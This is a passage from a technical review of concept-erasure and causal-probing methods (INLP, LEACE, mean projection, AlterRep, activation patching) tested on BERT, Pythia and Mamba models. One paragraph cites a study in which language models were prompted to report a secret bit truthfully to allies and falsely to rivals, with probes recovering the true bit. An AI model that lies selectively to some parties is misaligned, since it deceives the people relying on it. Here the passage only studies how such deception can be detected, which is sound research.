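Belrose and colleagues tested how much this matters by removing part-of-speech information at every layer of several language models. They compared LEACE with spectral attribute removal (SAL), an orthogonal projection that also meets the covariance condition. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, LEACE raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while SAL raised it to 3.24. Removing an equal number of random directions left the loss at 0.69. A predictor that uses only the frequency of each token has a loss of 2.90. LLaMA therefore did worse after SAL than if it had ignored context, and missing grammatical information alone can hardly explain that. Belrose and colleagues note that if they had used only SAL, they would have overestimated the model's reliance on part of speech.

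LEACE can break a network too. It left EleutherAI's Pythia 6.9B model with a loss of 3.57, worse than the 2.66 achieved by predicting from token frequencies alone. Because LEACE's projection is oblique, it can also lengthen activations, which an orthogonal projection never does. In early experiments, activations at certain layers of some models grew until the output was no longer a valid number. The researchers solved this by blending LEACE with the orthogonal projection wherever LEACE alone would have increased the total variance.

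They also returned to BERT and removed coarse part of speech, here with 18 classes, from one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP lowered the rank by 360, yet a probe could still partly recover part of speech, whereas LEACE lowered the rank by 17. Word prediction suffered most at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE, which did only mild damage up to layer 8. Elazar and colleagues had also identified layer 11 in the unmasked setting.

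### Word prediction after each kind of erasure

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues ran the full amnesic procedure, with both controls, on dependency and the two part-of-speech labels, but could not obtain the data for the other three properties. The table gives word accuracy in percent for the unmasked setting, where intact BERT reaches 94.12%. Each random control removes the same number of directions as the method above it nominally removes.

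| Erasure at the final layer | Dependency | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.74 | 14.60 | 72.95 |
| Random control for INLP | 4.67 | 4.86 | 90.21 |
| MP | 79.49 | 65.39 | 86.87 |
| Random control for MP | 93.98 | 93.85 | 94.05 |
| LEACE | 86.82 | 70.96 | 90.18 |
| Random control for LEACE | 93.71 | 94.01 | 93.95 |
| INLP, gold label restored | 87.06 | 92.23 | 96.56 |
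| MP, gold label restored | 96.75 | 96.81 | 96.80 |
| LEACE, gold label restored | 96.58 | 96.83 | 96.79 |

With INLP, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of the three properties. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues infer that INLP cannot establish a causal link in these cases. They are right, but this result is not evidence that the INLP directions matter less than random ones, because in both cases the random control removed far more of the activation than INLP did. The control for dependency removed 779 random directions, which deleted the activation completely and left accuracy at 4.67%, as in the original masked experiment. The control for fine part of speech removed 765 random directions and left three dimensions, while INLP left more than a hundred.

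MP and LEACE do not have this problem. Their random controls stay within half a point of intact BERT, while removing the grammatical directions lowers accuracy well below the control. The difference is 14 points with MP and 7 with LEACE for dependency labels, 28 and 23 for fine part of speech, and 7 and 4 for coarse part of speech. Tests with newly trained probes showed that both methods had removed most of the information a linear classifier could use. After LEACE, for instance, a probe for dependency labels was right 14.33% of the time, compared with 74.65% before erasure and 11.44% for always guessing the most common label.

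The order is the same in the masked setting. Accuracy is 56.98% without erasure. LEACE lowers it to 48.20% for dependency, 37.60% for fine part of speech and 50.44% for coarse part of speech. MP lowers it to 44.61%, 34.20% and 48.56%, respectively. Accuracy stays above 56.5% in all the corresponding random controls.

Restoring the gold label after MP or LEACE brings accuracy to almost 97% for all three properties, close to what one would expect from intact activations with labels added. After INLP, accuracy reaches only 87.06% for dependency, so INLP destroyed word information that the dependency label cannot replace. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also report that adding the label improves accuracy by 81 to 96 points, but these gains are not very informative, because for this test they removed part of the output module, which by itself pushed accuracy close to zero before they added the labels.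 Like the original experiment, this one does not include a comparison with an output layer retrained without the label.

### How far each method moves the activations

The random controls for MP and LEACE remove the same number of directions as the methods themselves, but they don't change the activations by the same amount. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured this change with the cosine similarity between activations before and after the erasure, which is 1 if an activation keeps its direction. For dependency, the average was 0.31 with INLP, 0.83 with MP and 0.92 with LEACE. Removing 41 random directions gave 0.97. For an orthogonal projection, the cosine equals the fraction of the vector's length that remains, so MP removed about 31% of the squared length and its control about 6%. MP might have done more harm than its control simply because it removed more.

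Removing 240 random directions, the control for INLP on coarse part of speech, gives a cosine of 0.83, the same as MP on dependency. The random removal lowered BERT's accuracy by 4 points, while MP on dependency lowered it by 15. For fine part of speech, MP had a cosine of 0.80 and lowered accuracy by 29 points. This is evidence that the loss of accuracy depends on which directions are removed, as well as on the size of the change. The comparison is imperfect because the average cosine would not show whether MP concentrates its change on fewer inputs or removes a component that is large on every input.

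The published cosines for LEACE are 0.95 for fine and 0.89 for coarse part of speech, but these two values are probably swapped. The random controls listed beside them are 0.99 for removing 45 directions and 0.97 for removing 12, and removing more random directions cannot, on average, leave the activation more similar to the original.

LEACE lowered the measured rank by 31, 34 and 9. MP lowered it by 12 and 16 for the first two properties but raised it by 17 for coarse part of speech. A linear map cannot raise the rank of a matrix, so the cause of the increase must be numerical, though Dobrzeniecka and colleagues suggest that the projection may have removed noise. Software typically counts a dimension only if the data vary enough along it compared with the largest dimension, and removing a large component lowers that threshold. The ranks after MP are 727, 723 and 756, exactly 768 minus the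 41, 45 and 12 directions removed. This suggests that the activations originally filled all 768 dimensions and that the starting figure of 739 was too low. The error is small compared with the roughly 600 dimensions that INLP removed for dependency and fine part of speech.

### Revised conclusions about BERT

The original data were consistent with BERT relying heavily on dependency labels or not at all. The new results support a moderate effect, of 7 to 14 points in the unmasked setting and 8 to 12 in the masked one. They therefore support Elazar and colleagues' claim that dependency matters for word prediction, though the original experiment did not.

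Coarse part of speech gave the clearest result in the original study, where removing it with INLP lowered performance by 28 points more than random removal did. In the repetition, erasing it still does more damage than random removal, but the gap is only 17 points with INLP, 7 with MP and 4 with LEACE. Most of the original loss probably came from removing over 200 directions to erase a property with 12 classes.

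Removing fine part of speech now has the largest effect of the three. Comparing it with dependency is also fairer than before, since the two have similar numbers of classes and MP disturbs the activations about equally in both cases. Yet removing fine part of speech has twice the effect of removing dependency with MP, and three times the effect with LEACE. One reason may be that a narrow grammatical class can consist of very few words. Its mean is then close to the activations for those words, so erasing the class also erases much of what identifies them.

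The breakdown by word type supports the earlier explanation that BERT uses part of speech to narrow down the candidates. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues removed coarse part of speech, accuracy on determiners fell from 88% to about 21% with both MP and LEACE. Accuracy on verbs fell by 10 points with INLP but did not change with MP or LEACE. Accuracy on prepositions fell by 22 points with INLP, did not change with MP, and rose by 9 points with LEACE. The losses on verbs and prepositions with INLP therefore seem to come from damage to other information. However, the sample was small. For example, accuracy on pronouns fell from exactly 100% to exactly 50% with all three methods.

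### Limits of the more precise methods

A few extreme activations can pull a class mean away from where most of the class lies. Suppose a grammatical property determines the first of two coordinates, and the second is irrelevant. One class has nine activations at (1, 0) and an outlier at (1, 100), so its mean is (1, 10). The other class has ten activations at (−1, 0). MP removes the direction (2, 10), which lies mostly along the irrelevant coordinate, and the two means then coincide. But the ordinary activations move only to about (0.96, −0.19) and (−0.96, 0.19), and a boundary at zero on the first coordinate still classifies 19 of the 20 activations correctly. Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose replacing the mean with a multidimensional median, though this takes a lot of computation in hundreds of dimensions.

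LEACE has the same weakness because its condition also concerns means. Its guarantee against every linear probe applies to expected convex loss, but a linear score can still rank or sort examples well when the means are equal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes this point for AUROC, which measures how often a score ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other.

Neither MP nor LEACE can separate a property from whatever correlates with it. If determiners are on average more frequent than nouns, their mean activations will also differ along any direction that encodes word frequency, and equalising the means removes that difference too. Kumar and colleagues' objection to probes therefore applies in part to these methods. They no longer depend on where a probe places its boundary, but they still erase every average difference between the classes. A newer method, SPLINCE,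 prevents linear probes from recovering the property while preserving the covariance between the activations and a task label that the researcher specifies. This choice needs care in an amnesic experiment, which is meant to measure how much of the task depends on the property.

The choice of method also doesn't explain every difference between the repetition and the original. For fine part of speech, INLP removed 765 directions instead of 585, so its random control did far more damage. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference to random factors in INLP, such as the probes' starting weights, which affect how many rounds it needs. They report one run per condition but say that some repeated runs gave similar results.

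Like INLP, MP and LEACE remove only linear information. On the GloVe vectors, a small nonlinear network still recognised gender with 81.6% accuracy after MP, compared with 85.0% after INLP, so INLP's extra rounds had not removed gender more thoroughly. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can hide a concept from nonlinear classifiers without serious damage unless they know in detail how the data arose. However, *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2025) scored methods on both completeness and selectivity, and found that nonlinear interventions were almost always more reliable than linear ones.

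Nonlinear traces matter even at BERT's final layer, where Elazar and colleagues had expected them to be of little use. The output layer is linear, but choosing the word with the highest score is a nonlinear operation. After LEACE removed fine part of speech, BERT still predicted 71% of the words correctly. Knowing a word is usually enough to tell its part of speech, so the activations must still have carried much of that information in a form BERT could use. The 23-point loss measures the effect of making the class averages equal, and BERT's full reliance on part of speech could be greater.

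## Refitting the probe: when the information survives the projection

INLP damaged BERT by removing too much. Many experimenters instead project out only the one direction their probe found, which disturbs the network less but may leave the property in place. In a single-author preprint from June 2026, Jiang tested for this by training a new probe on the ablated activations, a step this report calls the refit check. In small networks trained on artificial tasks, the new probe could almost always still detect the property.

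### Three tasks with a known internal state

In each of Jiang's tasks, a network must track a state as it reads a sequence, so the experimenter knows what to probe for at every position. In the parity task, the network reads a string of zeros and ones and outputs whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In the S3 task, named after the group of permutations of three objects, each token either swaps two of the objects or rotates all three, and the network outputs which of the six possible arrangements results. In the Dyck task, the network reads a sequence of two types of brackets and outputs the current nesting depth, from 0 to 10.

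The networks were a transformer, two older recurrent designs (LSTM and GRU) that update a hidden state one token at a time, and two newer recurrent designs (Mamba and Mamba-2) with simpler updates. Each had four layers and 128-dimensional activations. Jiang trained each architecture four times on each task, for 60 runs in all. Jiang also fine-tuned three pretrained language models on these tasks: Mamba-130M and two transformers, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M.

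### How a second copy spoils both conclusions

Suppose an activation stores a binary property y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe uses only the first coordinate. Projecting that coordinate out gives h' = (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate without loss.

The ablation leaves a copy of y in the activation, so its effect on accuracy doesn't show whether the network depends on y. If the later layers use the removed copy, accuracy drops sharply, and the experimenter concludes that the network depends on y. If they use the remaining copy, accuracy stays the same, and the experimenter concludes that it doesn't.

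Jiang's example assumes that the probe picks one of two identical copies, whereas most probes would use both. But the information can survive projecting out even the best linear probe if one copy is noisier than the other. Let y be +1 or −1, and let each copy be y plus independent noise, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2. The best probe gives the cleaner copy four times the weight, so its direction is (4, 1). Projecting this out leaves only the perpendicular direction, (1, −4). Along that direction, scaled to length one, the class means are −0.73 and +0.73 and the standard deviation is about 0.20, so a new probe is still right more than 99.9% of the time. Mean projection would instead remove (1, 1), the direction between the class means, and no linear probe could then do better than guessing.

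Researchers still draw causal conclusions from single directions. For example, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) projects a probe's direction out of a language model at layer 20, which changes the model's behaviour on 18.1% of the test statements. This is good evidence that the direction affects behaviour. But the unchanged behaviour on the other 82% doesn't show that the information was unnecessary, since the model could have used another copy of it.

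### Probe accuracy after one projection

In the transformer's first layer, probe accuracy on bracket depth was 1.000 before the projection and 1.000 after refitting. In Mamba's last layer, accuracy on parity went from 0.987 to 0.988. After Jiang removed one direction, the refitted probe was within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of the 60 runs. Both exceptions were runs of Mamba on parity, and only one differed substantially. Refitted probes also recovered their accuracy when Jiang removed every direction that the original probe used to tell the classes apart (five for S3 and ten for bracket depth).

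Deleting one direction reduced the networks' accuracy on the bracket task by close to a third, although the refitted probe could predict depth as well as before. Jiang also removed random directions along which the activations varied as much as along the probe's direction, to within 20%, and accuracy fell by at most 0.4% in relative terms. The size of the disturbance therefore doesn't explain the larger loss. The later layers depended on the probe's direction in particular, even though other directions carried the same information.

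A refitted probe can also recover information from a component that an ablation shrank but did not remove. If an invertible matrix A turns h into Ah, a probe with weights w on h has an exact equivalent on Ah, with weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw. For example, if A halves a component, doubling its weight keeps the probe's output the same. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) makes this point about filters that shrink some directions without deleting them. The weights of later layers are not refitted, so the model's output may change even though no information has been lost.

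However, a refitted probe may score highly because it has learned a property correlated with the erased one. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gave language models a secret bit to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the expected answer are identical, so a probe trained only on these conversations could learn either. For one version of the prompt, a newly fitted probe and a probe carried over from another version were both perfect on held-out ally conversations. In conversations with rivals, the new probe's AUROC for the true bit was 0.080, while the carried-over probe's was 0.986. In an ablation experiment, a similar ambiguity could make an erased property seem to have survived. The risk is smaller in Jiang's parity task, where the inputs are random strings and few other properties predict the answer.

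### Removing directions until the probe fails

To remove the remaining copies, Jiang used INLP, deleting one direction at a time until a fresh probe was at chance or 100 directions had gone. The measure of damage is the relative drop,

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

A network that falls from 100% to 60% on parity, where chance is 50%, has a relative drop of 0.80.

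On parity and S3, removing a single direction produced relative drops of 0 to 4.9%. After INLP, nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture had average drops between 0.78 and 0.98, while removing the same number of random directions caused drops of at most 0.039. The exception was Mamba on parity, with an average drop of 0.46 and a standard deviation of 0.40. Jiang concludes that the networks relied on representations that had looked irrelevant when only one direction was removed.

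The size of this contrast is uncertain, because an appendix to the preprint reports much larger single-direction drops on parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, without explaining the discrepancy. In 12 of the 15 combinations, at least one INLP run also reached the limit of 100 directions with the fresh probe still above chance. For the LSTM on parity, the fresh probe still averaged 85.9% accuracy, yet the network had a relative drop of 0.965. This drop shows that the network's fixed output weights depended on the deleted directions, while a refitted probe could use others. By the argument from the two copies, it can't show that the LSTM needed parity.

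Even a complete erasure would be weak evidence of how the networks compute parity or S3. The erased property is the answer, and Jiang usually erased it at the last layer, after which the network has little left to do but output it. Erasing it there should ruin performance in almost any network. The bracket task is more informative because the transformer's first layer already encodes depth and three more layers follow.

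### Why the number of random directions matters

On the bracket task, INLP reached the limit of 100 directions in every run. Removing that many random directions was also very destructive. The table gives average results for this task, where chance accuracy is 0.091.

| Architecture | Relative drop at 32 directions, INLP / random | Relative drop at 100 directions, INLP / random | Fresh probe after 100 INLP directions |
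|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.829 / 0.038 | 0.932 / 0.586 | 0.314 |
| Mamba | 0.564 / 0.032 | 0.699 / 0.307 | 0.446 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.672 / 0.010 | 0.850 / 0.354 | 0.402 |
| LSTM | 0.571 / 0.281 | 0.857 / 0.631 | 0.422 |
| GRU | 0.726 / 0.140 | 0.904 / 0.641 | 0.381 |

Removing k random directions from a d-dimensional space shrinks a linear score w·h to (d − k)/d of its original value on average, and also adds random errors. With 128 dimensions, 75% of the score remains on average after 32 removals, but only 22% after 100. Parity seems to survive even this, since random removal barely affected the parity networks. A much weaker signal is enough to tell odd from even, as long as its sign stays right. Telling eleven depths apart needs more precision, so the same errors do more harm.

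Jiang therefore compares the networks at 32 directions. The targeted drop is much larger than the random one for the transformer and both Mamba models, but the evidence is weaker for the LSTM and GRU. A probe could still read depth well above chance after 100 directions were removed, so removing 32 can't have erased it either. Removing more directions would erase depth more completely, but the random control, which is harmless at 32 directions, would then damage the network.

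LEACE might avoid this choice. It would need to remove only one direction for parity, five for S3 and ten for bracket depth. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* reports that removing one direction with LEACE reduced two scores from fresh probes to 0.663 and 0.730, about as far as removing 20 with INLP (0.669 and 0.752). After random removals, the scores were about 0.89 and 0.93. LEACE's guarantee covers only the data used to fit it, and 120 examples were evidently too few for the erasure to carry over fully to new ones, but Jiang's tasks can generate as many examples as needed.

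### The same test in pretrained models

The pretrained models showed the same contrast on parity. Removing a single direction reduced Pythia-160M's above-chance accuracy by at most 3.6%, and Mamba-130M's by 0.02% at the layer where parity was most readable. INLP, now with a limit of 256 directions, produced relative drops of 0.71 and 0.89, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 for random directions. The INLP averages are imprecise, with standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.19 over four runs each.

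Erasure was again mostly incomplete, with only 4 of the 16 runs across parity and bracket depth reaching chance. After INLP on parity, fresh probes still averaged 53.8% accuracy in Pythia and 63.5% in Mamba. Jiang suggests that 768 dimensions store the answer more redundantly than 128 do, and treats the measured drops as lower bounds on the drops that complete erasure would cause. The measured drops are not lower bounds on how much the models rely on parity, because the deleted directions may also have carried other information.

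On the bracket task, INLP caused a drop of 0.92 in Pythia, but random removal already caused a drop of 0.42. The 256 directions make up a third of the space. In Mamba, the drops were 0.71 with INLP and 0.10 with random removal.

### Measurement errors that resemble findings

An ablation can also fail because the experimenter fits the probe on one vector and edits another. A Mamba block returns its own output and the incoming residual stream separately, and the stream after the block is their sum. Software that saves only the incoming stream therefore misses the block's own output. Jiang measured the resulting error at 31% of the vector's length in the middle of the network and over 90% at either end. With Pythia, a standard software option returns the last layer's activation after the final normalisation, but an ablation edits it before. When the probe and the ablation used the same vector,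 removing one direction at layer 19 of the pretrained Mamba reduced the model's above-chance accuracy on the bracket task by 46%, although an earlier analysis had suggested that no single layer was sensitive to the ablation.

Rescaling the activations before fitting the probe can cause another error. Researchers often divide each coordinate by its standard deviation σ, and they must then divide the probe's weights by σ as well to get a direction in the original space. Suppose two coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and the probe's weights on the rescaled data are 1 and 0.1. In the original space, the weights become 0.1 and 1. The first coordinate contributed most to the probe's output, but projecting out the probe's direction leaves 99% of that coordinate in place.

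To detect this, Jiang compared how much the activations vary along the probe's direction and along random directions. In most cases the variance along the probe's direction was tens of times as large. For the pretrained Mamba on parity, the ratio of the two variances averaged 1.0, so the loss of 0.02% was uninformative. Jiang disregards single-direction results when the ratio is below three.

Ties between layers can also mislead. On the bracket task, every small architecture had perfect probe accuracy at two to four consecutive layers, so chance determined which layer was selected as the best. For the four-layer Mamba, this was the third layer in two runs and the fourth in the other two. Removing the probe's direction lowered the model's accuracy by 12% to 14% at the third layer and had no effect at the fourth. Averaging the four runs would make the model look unstable, even though the difference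 came from ablating different layers. Jiang instead uses the earliest layer within half a point of the best accuracy.

Even without ties, the layer where a probe reads a feature best may not be the layer where ablating it does the most harm. In Pythia-160M, probes read bracket depth best at layer 11, the last layer, but removing the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7. The corresponding layers were 23 and 19 in the pretrained Mamba, and 22 and 9 in Pythia-410M. Jiang presents this mismatch as true of every pretrained model in the study, but the evidence comes from the bracket task. On parity, probe accuracy and ablation damage in Pythia-160M peak at the same layer, though the drop from ablation there is smaller than its standard deviation.

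### Information that linear probes cannot read

One run of Mamba on parity ended differently from all the others. INLP reached chance after 23 directions, with a fresh probe at 51.4%, but the network still solved the task as well as before. The ablation was at the last layer, so no later block could have copied the answer from another position. The activation probably still contained parity in a nonlinear form that the final normalisation and output layer could use. Jiang found that nonlinear probes were at most 0.75 points better than linear ones at the key layers, but that comparison used intact activations, so it doesn't rule out nonlinear traces after erasure.

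Such traces survive, for example, when one class consists of the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the other of (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have a mean of zero, so LEACE would remove nothing. A nonlinear probe could still separate them using the product of the two coordinates, which is +1 for the first class and −1 for the second.

One remedy is to add products and other nonlinear functions of the coordinates as new dimensions, and then project in the larger space. Kernel methods do this implicitly, using a function called a kernel that measures the similarity between two activations. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) removed gender from GloVe vectors in this way and trained a small network to map the result back to the original space. Each erasure removed only the form of the information that its own kernel could pick up. A classifier using the same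 polynomial kernel as the erasure recognised gender with 59% accuracy, down from above 99%. But a classifier using a polynomial kernel with different settings still reached 98%, and a neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel the erasure had used.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, also used an orthogonal projection, but chose it to match the classes' whole distributions, whereas mean projection matches only their averages. When they kept 150 of the 768 dimensions of BERT activations of biographies, a nonlinear probe recognised gender 55.9% of the time, close to the 53.5% for guessing, but accuracy at predicting professions fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. When they kept 50 dimensions, both accuracies were 54.1%. An amnesic experiment that used such a severe projection would have the same problem as one that used INLP.

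Nonlinear maps can hide more of a concept while preserving more of the other information, at least for one chosen task. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that the best earlier methods left nonlinear probes 8 to 14 points above chance on BERT. Their method, which trains a series of small networks, brought the probes close to chance. But it produces vectors in a new coordinate system, which the original network's later layers could not process without retraining, so it can't be used for amnesic probing.

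Even for the newest methods, whether erasure appears to work depends on which probes the experimenter tries. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports testing each erased dataset with three kinds of nonlinear probe. On the biographies, all three predicted gender with accuracy within 3.1 points of the 53.7% from guessing, while accuracy on professions stayed at 73% or higher. After the method removed the author's race from a set of tweets, a four-layer neural network predicted race with 52.9% accuracy, less than three points above guessing. A much simpler probe, which labels each tweet by its nearest neighbours, reached 57.3%.

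## Removing a property compared with changing its value

An experimenter who wants to know whether a network uses a property can erase it or give it a different value. In "The boy with the keys ___ the door", the missing verb has to agree with "boy", so BERT must identify the subject as singular. A nullifying intervention removes the subject's number, leaving it neither singular nor plural. A counterfactual intervention makes the subject plural, as if the sentence were about "the boys", and the experimenter checks whether BERT now gives "lock" a higher probability than "locks".

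Removing grammatical number from BERT's activation for a subject probably leaves a state that no real sentence could produce, because an English subject is either singular or plural. Some real sentence could produce the state that results from changing singular to plural. A subject like "the sheep" leaves the number open, but BERT may not represent it the way a projection would. Suppose an activation's component along the number direction is near −3 for singular subjects and near 3 for plural ones. Projecting the direction out sets the component to 0, a value that later layers may never have received in training. Changing −3 to 3 gives them a familiar value, although its combination with the rest of the activation can still be unusual.

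### Flipping the directions that INLP finds

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, turned INLP into a counterfactual method called AlterRep. It works for properties with two values, which one can call positive and negative:

1. Run INLP for m rounds to obtain m perpendicular directions w₁, …, w_m, here scaled to length one.
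2. Split the activation h into its projection onto the nullspace, h_N, and its components along these directions.
3. Give all the components the sign of the desired value, and multiply them by a constant α.
4. Add h_N back and run the remaining layers.

In one line, the positive and negative versions are

h⁺ = h_N + α Σ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ  and  h⁻ = h_N − α Σ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ

If h = (−2, 0.5, 3) and the first two coordinates are the probe directions, INLP returns (0, 0, 3). AlterRep with α = 1 gives h⁺ = (2, 0.5, 3), changing only the first component because only that one had the wrong sign. With α = 4, it gives (8, 2, 3).

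If every component has the wrong sign and α = 1, the result is (2P − I)h, where P is INLP's projection. This is the mirror image of h across the nullspace, and the projected activation Ph lies halfway between the two. The reflection preserves the activation's length, so a normalisation step that divides by the length rescales the rest of the vector as before. With α = 4, the length in the example grows from 3.6 to 8.8, so the same step shrinks the rest of the vector more.

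AlterRep also treats zero as the boundary between the two values. If the components were near 1 for one value and near 5 for the other, both would already be positive, and h⁺ with α = 1 would change nothing.

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues used the method to study relative clauses in BERT. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb is outside the relative clause "the officers love" and should agree with "skater". If BERT uses the clause boundary to choose the verb, changing the activation to encode that the verb is inside the clause should make "are" more likely, and the opposite change should make "is" more likely. Neither change should matter when both nouns are singular or both are plural. The researchers used INLP to find eight directions for the clause boundary. All verbs in the training sentences were in the past tense, which has the same form for singular and plural,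 so the probes were unlikely to learn verb number instead.

With α = 4, the "inside" version raised the probability of the wrong verb by up to 14 percentage points, at layer 7 of 12. The "outside" version lowered it by at most 2 points, which is within the margin of error, but the probability started at only 8% and had little room to fall. In sentences where BERT had preferred the wrong verb, the "outside" version lowered that verb's probability by up to 16 points. This larger drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because random disturbance can also make a wrong answer less wrong. The intervention had no significant effect on the control sentences, and using ten random subspaces instead produced only small changes that did not fit the predictions.

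One advantage of changing a value, as in this experiment, is that researchers can predict which error BERT will make and in which sentences. With amnesic probing, they can usually predict only that performance will fall. General damage would be unlikely to produce the same pattern. The predicted changes occurred only at layers 5 to 8, although probes could detect the clause boundary with over 90% accuracy at every layer above the word embeddings. At α = 8, and to a lesser degree at 6, errors also rose in the control sentences. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that such large values may push the activations too far from their usual distribution.

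### Copying a value from another input

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, takes the new value from a real input. The experimenter runs the network on a "source" sentence and saves an activation, then runs it on a "base" sentence, replaces the corresponding activation with the saved one, and lets the computation continue. Copying the whole activation would transfer everything it encodes, including which words the source contains. To change only one property, one can copy a subspace:

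h' = (I − VVᵀ) h_base + VVᵀ h_source

The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors. The first term is the nullspace projection, and the second replaces the removed component with the one from the source. Each part therefore comes from a real input, but there may be no single input that produces both.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) proposed distributed alignment search, a way to learn this subspace, in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The experimenter writes a simple algorithm that the network might implement and predicts what the algorithm would output if one of its variables took its value from the source. The experimenter then uses gradient descent to search for a rotation of the activation space in which swapping a few coordinates makes the network give the predicted outputs. The network's weights stay fixed. Interchange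 intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output.

Their smallest example is a network that computes "p and q" from two inputs, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It has two hidden values,

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q  and  h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. Let the base be p = 0, q = 1 and the source p = 1, q = 1. Giving the base the source's p should produce "true". But copying h₁ changes the sum from 0.60 to 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer remains "false", because each hidden value mixes both inputs. Rotating the activation by 20 degrees separates them into the coordinates p and q. Copying the first of these gives a sum of 1.88 and the right answer.

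Projecting out the direction for p in this network would set p to false rather than remove it, because zero is the code for "false". Whether a projection removes a property or changes its value therefore depends on how the network encodes that property.

Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects are either both matched or both unmatched. Distributed alignment search found subspaces in the first layer for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches", with an accuracy of up to 100%, compared with at most 73% from swapping groups of individual neurons. They also studied a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by one word, such as "taxi" and "car". A subspace at layer 9 behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word implies the second.

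However, a second rotation split this subspace into one part for each word's identity, with an accuracy of 97% to 98%. BERT had apparently stored the two words separately and had not yet computed the relation between them. An interchange intervention can therefore have exactly the predicted effect while changing more than the experimenter intended. The subspaces in the equality network did not split this way, which supports the claim that the network had computed whether the objects matched.

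The search also makes success easier. Its accuracies here are the best of three runs, measured on the examples used to fit the rotation. On untrained networks that performed at chance, it failed when the layers were small but raised the score when they were orders of magnitude wider than the input. A learned subspace may also affect the output through directions that the network barely uses on ordinary inputs, which is called the subspace patching illusion. Later versions give the search more freedom. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which studied the language model Alpaca, also uses gradient descent to choose the number of swapped dimensions, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the search in terms of any learnable invertible map, such as a rotation.

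### Scoring completeness and selectivity

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* compares nullifying and counterfactual methods on the same task. Canby, Davies and colleagues used over 300,000 test sentences from Wikipedia in which BERT has to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. The interventions targeted the number of the subject and were meant to leave alone the number of any non-subject noun just before the verb, such as "keys" in the example above.

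They trained separate "validation probes" to predict both properties from unaltered activations, then applied these probes after each intervention. A refit check instead trains new probes on the altered activations. The validation probes stay fixed, as the network's later layers do, so they test how a decoder that hasn't adapted to the intervention responds to the altered activation.

For a counterfactual intervention, completeness is one minus the distance between the probe's output and complete certainty in the new value. The distance is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. With two possible values, completeness is simply the probability that the probe gives to the new one. A nullifying intervention should leave the probe undecided, so if p is the probability of "singular", then

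completeness = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

which is 1 at p = 0.5 and 0 when the probe is certain of either value.

Selectivity measures how little the intervention changes the probe's output for the other property, with the largest possible change scaled to 1. If the probe gave "keys" a 90% probability of being plural before the intervention and 60% after it, the probability changed by 0.3 out of a possible 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9 = 0.67.

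Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness C and selectivity S, 2CS/(C + S). INLP had a completeness of 0.3308 and a selectivity of 0.7792, so its reliability was

2 × 0.3308 × 0.7792 / (0.3308 + 0.7792) = 0.5155 / 1.1100 = 0.464

The ordinary average would be 0.555. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower score, so an intervention that does nothing cannot score well just by being perfectly selective.

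### Nullifying and counterfactual methods compared

The study tested two nullifying methods, INLP and RLACE. RLACE chooses a projection so that even the best linear probe performs as badly as possible. The counterfactual methods were AlterRep, FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, the last three of which come from research on fooling image classifiers. These three train a nonlinear probe and then change the activation, within a limit on each coordinate, to make the probe predict the desired value. FGSM takes a single step, PGD takes 40 small ones, and AutoAttack combines several attacks. The table gives the results at BERT's final layer, with each method at the strength that maximised its reliability.

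| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Counterfactual, linear | 1.0000 | 0.7162 | 0.8346 |
| FGSM | Counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.8923 | 0.3994 | 0.5518 |
| AutoAttack | Counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.8433 | 0.3692 | 0.5136 |
| PGD | Counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.7343 | 0.3897 | 0.5092 |
| INLP | Nullifying, linear | 0.3308 | 0.7792 | 0.4644 |
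| RLACE | Nullifying, linear | 0.2961 | 0.7782 | 0.4290 |

AlterRep scores much higher than INLP, although it uses the same probe directions. The other counterfactual methods score only slightly higher than INLP and do much more damage to the second property. The order changes at earlier layers. In the revised version of the study, the nonlinear methods are the most reliable at layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep is the most reliable at layers 10 to 12. INLP and RLACE have the lowest scores at nearly every layer.

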